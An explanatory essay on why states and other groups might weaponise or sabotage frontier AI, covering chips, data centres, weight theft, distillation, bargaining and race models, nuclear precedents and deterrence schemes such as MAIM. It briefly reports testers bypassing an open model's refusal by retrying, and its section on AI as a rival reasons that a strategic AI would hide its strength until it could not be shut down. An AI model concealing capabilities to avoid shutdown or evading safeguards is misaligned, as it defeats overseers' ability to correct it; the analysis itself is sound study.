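# Why states and non-state groups might weaponise or suppress advanced AI

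## What it means to weaponise or suppress advanced AI, and who might try

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the projects that build them. To weaponise frontier AI is to use a system, or what it produces, to harm or coerce an opponent, as when a government uses a model to find a way into a rival's power grid. To suppress it is to stop, slow, damage or deny someone else's AI development or use. Suppression ranges from refusing to sell a country chips to bombing its data centres. One act can be both, as when a state uses its own AI to wreck a rival's.

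Much of the argument is about systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, though definitions vary. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at most economically useful cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages that such advanced AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue opponents while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, for instance by destroying their infrastructure in a sudden cyberattack. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome nuclear deterrence, perhaps by locating every hidden submarine and mobile launcher. A strategic monopoly is more commonly called a decisive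 strategic advantage, and most discussion of attacking AI projects stems from the fear that a rival will gain one.

### The parts of an AI project

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus the instructions for doing arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, thousands of chips run the model over an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, developers refine the model with specialised data and with trial and error, rewarding it when it completes a task such as repairing software. Both stages use compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing they supply, and the balance between them has shifted fast. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5%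 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights. The developer loads this file onto chips in data centres, and customers send requests over the internet and get answers without having access to the weights. An opponent can target any part of this arrangement, but the available methods differ considerably between parts.

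Chips are the easiest part to withhold. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the finest features. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The controls also work slowly, because developers keep training frontier models with a leading chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release, so a country that loses its supplier falls behind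 as its stock ages. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and wants them tighter, but it competes with the Chinese companies they hold back.

Data centres are hard to hide and cannot be moved quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and cover an area larger than 450 soccer fields. Anyone with satellite images and public permits can follow the construction of such sites, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* tracked 13 large American ones this way. A host government can take over a data centre, and an enemy can hack it, cut its power or hit it with a missile. Whether that would stop a project, and whether the attacker would accept the consequences, are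 separate questions. The 13 sites together held only about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide by late 2025, so losing one would leave most of the world's capacity intact.

The weights are the part of an AI model most worth stealing, because a thief who copies them gets the product of the whole training run and needs only enough chips to run the model. The owner keeps the original, so the theft does not stop the owner from using it. In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a study for the US State Department that found that technical staff at many laboratories privately thought their security was too weak to resist sustained theft by a sophisticated attacker. That judgement predates every model now at the frontier, and outsiders have little evidence of whether it still holds.

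A rival can also copy much of a model's skill without obtaining the model's file. In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model through its ordinary online service and trains its own model on the answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and tries to flag such campaigns. Its early evidence suggests that these measures reduce what distillers obtain by 90–99%, though the company expects distillers to find workarounds.

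States can also recruit people who know how to build advanced AI, or stop them leaving, and violent groups can threaten them. Their know-how spreads through gossip, job moves and patient reconstruction from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A government can also put pressure on the company that employs these people, as when the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026).

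### Open-weight and closed models

All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights to itself. Such a model is closed, meaning that people can use it only through an interface the developer controls. By contrast, anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The difference matters a great deal for both weaponising and suppressing AI. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up those options permanently, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When one of the open models in the institute's tests refused a task, the testers got past the refusal just by trying again a few times.

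A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model without sending any data to the developer, and researchers can study its weights directly. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated corporate network cost about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, though the model stalled partway through the 32 steps. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, and an attack on the company that made it would not remove the copies held elsewhere.

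### Who leads in December 2026

By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may grow to as much as nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese laboratories. Much of the gap is due to compute, since the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that this advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, but that distillation closes about half of that gap.

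Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted in July. Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from roughly four to eight months, depending on who is measuring and what. In May Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability since January at four months. For skill at cyberattack, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven in October. In April CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, judged one leading Chinese open-weight model to be about eight months behind. These lags give defenders little time to prepare before open-weight models can do what the best closed models do today. In October Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security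 fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each.

These comparisons all rest on public releases, but the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or even stop training new ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Even these models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but they are in daily use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased model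 that Anthropic relied on heavily for coding and generating data. ChinaTalk's author personally estimates that unreleased models add about two months to the American lead. A foreign government trying to judge the true gap would have to make a similar guess or rely on espionage.

### Prevention and pre-emption

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. If a government bombed a rival's data centre because the site might, in two years, train a system able to disarm it, the attack would be preventive, since the rival was not about to attack and the case for bombing rested on a forecast. If the rival already had the system and was preparing to launch a crippling cyberattack with it that night, bombing the data centre would be pre-emptive. Governments have an obvious motive to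 describe preventive attacks as pre-emptive, since that sounds more like self-defence.

Proposals to sabotage AI projects are nearly always preventive. They include Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence set out by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which rivals would be expected to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Two older ideas help explain why states might be tempted to act preventively. One is what theorists of war call a commitment problem, in which a rising power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The other is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe and prompt them to respond. AI may also reduce the difference between preventive and pre-emptive action. If a system could go from worrying to overwhelming in a few months, a government would have little time to wait for proof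 that an attack was coming.

### Who might try

The United States and China are the leading AI states. Each wants the military and economic strength that AI may bring, and each fears being at the other's mercy. They have the widest reach of any actor, with AI developers subject to their laws, intelligence services, and armed forces that can strike almost anywhere. They also have the most to lose, because each has cities and data centres that the other could strike, including with nuclear weapons.

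States that are weaker in AI want access to it and some protection from those who control it. Europe is wealthy but belongs to this group. According to Negele and colleagues, its companies were 6–12 months behind the frontier in late 2025, and it hosted 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A state can be weak in AI and still hold something the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with ASML, or own missiles that can reach a data centre. Fear of retaliation restrains such states, as does the fact that their own AI often comes from one of the countries they might offend.

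Terrorist organisations want to kill, frighten or extort on a larger scale than their numbers would otherwise allow. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about engineered pathogens and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These groups cannot build a frontier model, so they must rely on open-weight models and whatever they can get public AI services to produce. Many have no territory or industry to defend, which makes them hard to deter.

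Revolutionary movements and coup plotters want to rule a country, so they usually want it in working order. A movement outside the state starts with the same public AI tools as everyone else, while plotters inside a government, an army or an AI company may already have authority over a frontier system and would not need to steal one. Both groups risk prison or death if they fail.

People who oppose AI itself want it stopped, some because they think it threatens human survival. They can point to insiders who agree. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon responded by speaking out. Anyone who turned to violence could reach offices, power lines and individual staff, but would lose their liberty and public sympathy for the cause.

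The table sets these actors against three moves: seizing a system or its parts, using AI against an opponent, and blocking someone else's AI.

| Actor | Seize | Use | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI states | Commandeer developers at home; steal weights and know-how abroad | Cyberattack, new weapons, surveillance, economic pressure | Export controls, sabotage, military strikes |
| Weaker states | Distil or steal models; take over data centres on their soil | Open-weight models, or an ally's systems | Withhold a scarce input; hack or strike sites within reach |
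| Terrorist organisations | Hijack accounts; stealing weights would be much harder | Planning attacks, cybercrime, propaganda | Attack sites or staff, though stopping AI is rarely the aim |
| Revolutionary movements and coup plotters | Take control from inside a government or company | Surveillance, propaganda, doing the work of officials who refuse orders | Cut off opponents' access at the decisive moment |
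| Violent opponents of AI | Little interest | Little interest | Arson, sabotage, threats to staff |

### Where the main views divide

Some writers want states to threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance, some want their own side to get ahead and use its lead, and others recommend restraint. The right choice depends largely on what a lead is worth. Racing and sabotage both begin to look reasonable if an advantage of some months could grow into lasting control over everyone else, and reckless otherwise. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead over China how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

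The camps also disagree about whether a rival would see a decisive system coming in time to act, and whether an attacker could disable the project without starting a wider war. A more basic question is whether two governments that distrust each other could make and keep an agreement on AI.

It is unclear whether non-state groups want frontier AI at all, and how much uplift it would give them, meaning added ability to do harm beyond what existing tools provide. The usual remedy is to limit the strongest systems to a few people and guard access closely. That may keep the systems from terrorists, but it also reduces the number of people a coup plotter would need to win over.

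## Why a rival's growing strength can look like a reason to attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that understand this should prefer a deal to a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out to explain why they sometimes fight anyway. In his example, two sides dispute $100. Going to war costs each side $20 and gives it an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Both sides are therefore better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

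Suppose that countries A and B are in a dispute, that A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost them cA and cB, measured as fractions of the value of what they are disputing. Both prefer a peaceful division if A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. This range is cA + cB wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that neither government likes risk for its own sake, and that they can divide what they are disputing or compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere.

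Fearon finds two explanations convincing for why rational states miss these deals and go to war. The first is that governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reason to bluff, so one side may demand more than the other will give. The second is the commitment problem, which can make a rival's growth look like a reason to attack.

### When power is shifting

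In Fearon's model of preventive war, A and B face the same dispute every year, and A is about to become stronger. To keep B from attacking while A is still weak, A can offer B everything in dispute this year. But next year A will be able to demand more, and B will have to give way because its prospects in a war will be worse. A can promise now to hold back later, but no court or police force could enforce that promise. If B expects to lose enough in later years, it will attack even if it is offered everything this year. B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the change, cB is B's losses from fighting, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that both countries give to next year relative to this year.

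B attacks in this model because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger. It correctly judges A's strength and aims, and it need not expect A ever to invade. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States fought partly to stop Iraq gaining a hold over the world's oil, without fearing an Iraqi invasion of its own territory. Similarly, a government could feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence because the rival could dictate terms on trade or territory from then on, even if the government did not believe the rival planned to attack.

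Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. For patient states the condition is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause an attack, but if it destroys half, no rise is large enough. A country that grows slowly can avoid war by making gradual concessions to its rival. AI worries strategists partly because it might shift power within months.

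The same comparison applies to pre-emptive attack. When striking first improves the odds, a government that pauses to negotiate shifts power by giving that advantage to the other side. The comparison also applies to bargaining over sources of strength. Powell's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives its holder a military advantage. Advanced chips are also a source of strength, so a government that sold its rival more of them as part of a settlement would face a stronger rival in the next negotiation. But Powell shows that such concessions lead to war only if one of them produces a sudden jump in strength. If strength changes smoothly, the two sides can keep making small deals.

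An open build-up should also be less dangerous than it looks, because a government has good reason not to start an arms programme if a rival can see it and would attack before it succeeded. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* sets out this argument, by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, and concludes that preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is doing. Iran, for example, has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful, but it would say the same if it were building a bomb. Most AI projects are ambiguous in this way. Satellites can show a rival how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a cyberweapon.

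*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the run-up to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war, mostly because of commitment problems. The size of the risk depends on what governments believe about the technology and what they could do about it other than go to war.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two states dispute a stake worth 1 today and 5 over all later years. One of them would win a war now with probability 0.5, but its chance will fall to 0.1 once its rival's AI matures. War would reduce its gains by 1. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2. If it waits, it can expect at most 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, even if the rival hands over all of today's stake and later leaves it a share that matches its reduced strength. Because 1.5 is less than it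 can expect from fighting now, it attacks.

That calculation assumes that the AI will shift power. Suppose instead that the state thinks this will happen with probability b, and that otherwise its chance of winning will stay at 0.5. Waiting is then worth 3.5 − 2b, so war is better only if b exceeds 0.75. If war costs 2, fighting is worth only 1, and the state never attacks, even if it is certain that the AI will shift power.

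The state could also try to sabotage the AI, which reduces the state's payoff by 0.3 and stops the AI half the time. Success raises the state's chance of winning from 0.1 back to 0.5, a gain of 0.4 on a future worth 5. The expected gain is b × 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = b, so sabotage is worthwhile when b exceeds 0.3.

| Probability that the AI shifts power | Wait | Sabotage | War costing 1 | War costing 2 |
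|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

Low-risk, deniable sabotage becomes tempting when the danger seems much less likely than it would have to be to justify war. A state that thought the danger less likely than not would not bomb its rival but might still hack it. With these numbers, sabotage is the better choice even for a state that is certain about the AI, because it is worth 2.2 and war is worth 2. But if sabotage succeeded only one time in four, it would be worth 1.7 to that state, and war would be the better choice.

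The example leaves out retaliation, which matters most for sabotage. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival traces the sabotage and does damage worth 1 in return. The expected loss from sabotage then rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and the state has to be more confident to sabotage its rival than the example required for war. War would bring retaliation too, and its expected loss should include that. The example also ignores the losses from a later war. A weakened state that feared them would settle for less than a tenth of the future, so waiting is worth somewhat less than the table shows.

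### Formal models of the AI race

Most formal models of the AI race try to explain why states would race, and they usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another LessWrong essay, objects to applying the game to AI but gives a clear nuclear version of it. Building a bomb lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that is the only one to build takes 2 from its opponent. Both countries therefore build and finish at −1, when they could have had 0.

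In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries, with the United States and China in mind. Each chooses between developing AGI at a normal pace and rushing, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one rushes, the other has a lower probability x of coming first. If either country rushes, both lose an amount c, which stands for dangers such as an AI that escapes control.

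The outcome depends on whether the expected gain from rushing alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than c. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25 (again invented numbers), so the gain is 2. If c is 1, two careful countries can expect 6 each, but either could raise its own payoff to 7 by rushing. Both therefore rush and get 5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, the countries are in a coordination game. A country that rushes alone gets only 5, so once both are careful, neither has a reason to change.

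Rushing together is also stable, however large c is. Once its rival is rushing, a country faces the danger anyway, and holding back would only reduce its chance of winning. This assumes that a second hasty country adds nothing to the danger created by the first. If each hasty project added its own risk, a country could make itself safer by slowing down even while its rival raced, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game. Their model also assumes that both governments agree on how large the dangers and rewards are.

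In a longer version of the game, the countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI, and they earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the returns from careful development have time to add up. This suggests that agreements would be easiest to keep while AGI still seems far off, when governments feel the least need for them.

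Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma, is the better description. A government that races because it thinks superintelligence would be decisive must expect its rivals to think so too, and perhaps to go to war over it. It also runs a greater risk of losing control of the AI and of undermining democracy at home. They argue that governments that put survival first would each hold back if they could trust the others to do the same. If they are right, governments have a reason to want an agreement but still need a way to trust each other.

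None of these models lets a player attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds that option. The players are the United States and China, and the payoff in the basic game is economic growth. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but when they play only once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. This result depends on the assumption that each country is better off sabotaging whatever the other does, which is true only if sabotage takes few resources and retaliation is mild, as in the worked example.

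Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes matters worse. The finding about repeated play is surprising, since players who expect to meet again usually have more reason to cooperate. Fearon's paper offers a possible explanation in its example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each gladly shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings do not help them, because the one who is betrayed will be dead and unable to punish the other. If a lead in AI could be decisive, states would be in much the same position. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

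Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that shared danger would restrain anyone. In Tan's model, two states are close to AGI and each must decide whether to deploy it first. The AI is worth V and deploying it costs I. With probability π, the AI is aligned (it does what its makers intend), and the leader gets nearly all of its value while the follower gets a share S, which Tan takes to be close to zero. If the AI is misaligned, both states suffer a catastrophe and each lose D.

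Each state compares leading, which is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, with following, which is worth SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both and cancels out, so a state prefers to lead whenever the prize, V, is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π). Suppose I is 10, D is 100, S is zero and the AI has an even chance of being aligned (π = 0.5). A state would then deploy if the prize were worth more than 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these two figures the suicide region. With a prize of 60, the leader can expect −30, which is better than the follower's −50. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the upper limit from 120 to 1,020 but leaves the lower one at 20. A government that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry, and that reason grows stronger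 as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the damage it would suffer in retaliation counts fully against striking. With the same numbers, it would strike only for a prize worth more than 120, and a more destructive war would raise that figure. In Tan's race, by contrast, a state that holds back is still exposed to the catastrophe. Tan also argues that if the rival's AI works as intended, the rival will be too dominant for anyone to retaliate against.

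Tan's result depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower in the example were guaranteed about 45% of the prize, neither side would deploy until the prize was worth 220, the point at which the two countries would gain on balance. The result also assumes that if one state does not deploy, the other will. The follower's −50 is the harm from a rival's AI going wrong, and if neither state deployed, both would get 0. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, whereas the RAND model describes the choice before the race starts.

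States in Tan's model also cannot attack each other, so it does not show that every threat would fail. Retaliation after a rival has won might be hopeless, but a threat to wreck the project beforehand would impose a penalty on the leader alone, and that penalty would not cancel out. Tan finds that private penalties of this sort, such as a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys an uncertified AI, make states wait longer. MAIM, the scheme Hendrycks and colleagues propose, relies on sabotage before a rival wins.

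### What nuclear powers did

The results of these models depend on payoffs that the modellers chose, so they cannot show how governments actually behave. Nuclear history offers some evidence, because several governments have seen an enemy come close to acquiring a weapon that would permanently shift the balance of power, and had to decide whether to stop it.

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and some American officers and officials wanted to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. President Truman's advisers rejected the idea in NSC 68, a strategy paper of April 1950. They judged that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. When the Navy Secretary, Francis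 Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace in August 1950, the administration disowned the speech. The idea came up again under President Eisenhower as both countries developed hydrogen bombs, and by early 1955 his formal security policy ruled out preventive war. American leaders expected an enormous shift in power, but they thought war would be too destructive and was too unlikely to settle the conflict.

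In the early 1960s China was close to building a nuclear bomb. President Kennedy was alarmed, and his officials studied air strikes and covert action. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the military balance, and that bombing would probably only buy time, since China could rebuild and the United States might not have found every site. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, preferring to let China test. China tested a uranium bomb a month later, surprising American analysts who had expected plutonium. Washington had held back because it thought that the shift in power would be small and that an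 attack might well fail to prevent it.

Israel chose to attack Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. In April 1979 saboteurs, whom most accounts link to Israel, blew up reactor parts in a French warehouse, and in June 1980 someone murdered a leading scientist of the programme in Paris. Work continued, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to strike before Iraq loaded the fuel, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material. He also faced an election three weeks later and doubted that his opponent would act. Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little in response.

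Scholars disagree about whether the raid kept Iraq from building a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid and set up a larger, secret programme afterwards. If so, the attack destroyed one reactor but strengthened Iraq's motive for building a bomb.

Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged it, but David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the two had built it together. By his account, President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to bombing Iran or accepting an Iranian bomb, and hoped the sabotage would also persuade Israel not to attack.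 President Obama continued the operation. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months. The sabotage caused some delay, but Israel and the United States still bombed the enrichment sites in June 2025.

These decisions fit the theory fairly well. Governments held back when they faced a huge country and a long war. They acted when the target was exposed and the enemy could not hit back hard, or might never prove who was responsible. Four well-known cases are a weak basis for prediction, and a decisive strategic advantage would shift power more than any of these governments expected a rival's first nuclear weapons to. Even so, the cases suggest that if China or the United States moved against the other's AI, it would be more likely to try sabotage like Stuxnet than an air raid. In both Iraq and Iran, however, bombing followed the sabotage.

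### When the rival is the AI itself

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems. He considers AGIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about what we will do, and together have roughly as much power as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us. Between these extremes, fighting would harm both sides, as it does states, so both should prefer a deal. Goldstein argues that the AIs would not need a government of their own, since the conflict could be a civil war or a guerrilla campaign.

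He expects the usual obstacles to a deal to be worse than they are between states. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they reach decisions. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same facts, so they could easily disagree about who would win. The commitment problem would also be severe, because AI systems gain strength from every increase in data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and might learn to improve themselves. Any bargain would soon be out of date, and the stronger side would have little reason to honour it.

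Goldstein also points out that a war with an AI may be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes agreed, often tacitly, to spare cities or stay behind a border, because each side has cities and borders of its own and can expect the other to recognise the limit. An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory for us to spare in exchange for the safety of ours.

He therefore proposes that people monitor AI capabilities more closely, cap their growth, and build systems that reason more as humans do. More controversially, he suggests giving AI systems territory or a part in democratic politics, so that they would have something to lose. The cap is the proposal most directly relevant to preventive war. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength, and a cap would do this for the AI. Without a cap, humanity would be the declining power,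 with a reason to shut the systems down while it still could. A system able to reason strategically would have reason to expect this and to hide its strength until humans could no longer shut it down.

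## The case for threatening to sabotage any bid for superintelligence

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence can threaten to sabotage the project, hoping that the rival will never attempt it. Hendrycks and colleagues want the leading states to hold each other back in this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, wants a worldwide halt, with force as a last resort against anyone who breaks it.

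### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, published his case for threatening sabotage in March 2025. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument starts from the position of a country watching a rival build superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it may be able to disarm or dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI endangers every country, including those that did not build it. The watching country therefore has a reason to stop the project whichever outcome is more likely.

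Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, see the danger mainly in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. A small lead could grow very quickly, and the risk of losing control would rise because people would supervise little of the work. Even the developer's allies would have reason to worry. Promises would not help much. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because no one could force a state that can overcome nuclear deterrence to keep its promises.

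Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. It starts with espionage, which a government uses to learn how far its rival has got. Covert sabotage comes next, followed by open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis gives two reasons for climbing the ladder gradually. The target gets a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker can find out whether mild methods work before trying harsher ones.

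According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the world is already close to this situation, whether or not any government adopts it as policy. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. Frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to build underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

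These points show that states have the motive and some of the means to threaten sabotage, but not that threats are already holding anyone back. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, if the logic is so compelling, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Governments may not have believed that superintelligence was near. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes the prediction that rivals will slow each other down by threats from the recommendation that they should, which people often conflate.

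The recommendation comes with measures to keep the standoff stable:

- **Clear thresholds.** Governments would tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage. A recursion is the main example.
- **Remote sites.** Data centres would stand far from cities and military bases, so that an attack on one would kill few people and look less like the start of a war.
- **Inspection.** Governments would let rivals check where chips are and what data centres are doing, perhaps with AI doing some of the checking, so that nobody had to rely on spies alone.
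- **No fortification.** Governments would avoid heavily protecting AI projects against sabotage, because rivals could take that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

The ban on fortification means, as Delaney points out, that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the scheme as needing security strong enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to watch a project and disrupt it. That level would be hard to hit on purpose, and a laboratory that reached it might not stay there as the attackers' own AI improved.

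Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to gain some years in which states could move to a system they can verify. They argue that governments will not rush to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage is one. They also argue that a wary government would refuse a voluntary halt unless it could detect and stop cheating. Any agreement on AI needs a way to deal with cheating, and states that can already disable each other's projects have one before negotiations begin.

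### A worldwide halt, with force as a last resort

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published in *TIME* magazine. It called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and every large training run, including their own and their armed forces'. They would track every AI chip sold and cap the compute used in training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should fear a breach of the halt more than a shooting war between nations.

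If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, a limited war would be the lesser harm. The argument is much weaker for someone who puts the risk of extinction at a few per cent, or who worries that intelligence reports about a computing cluster might be wrong.

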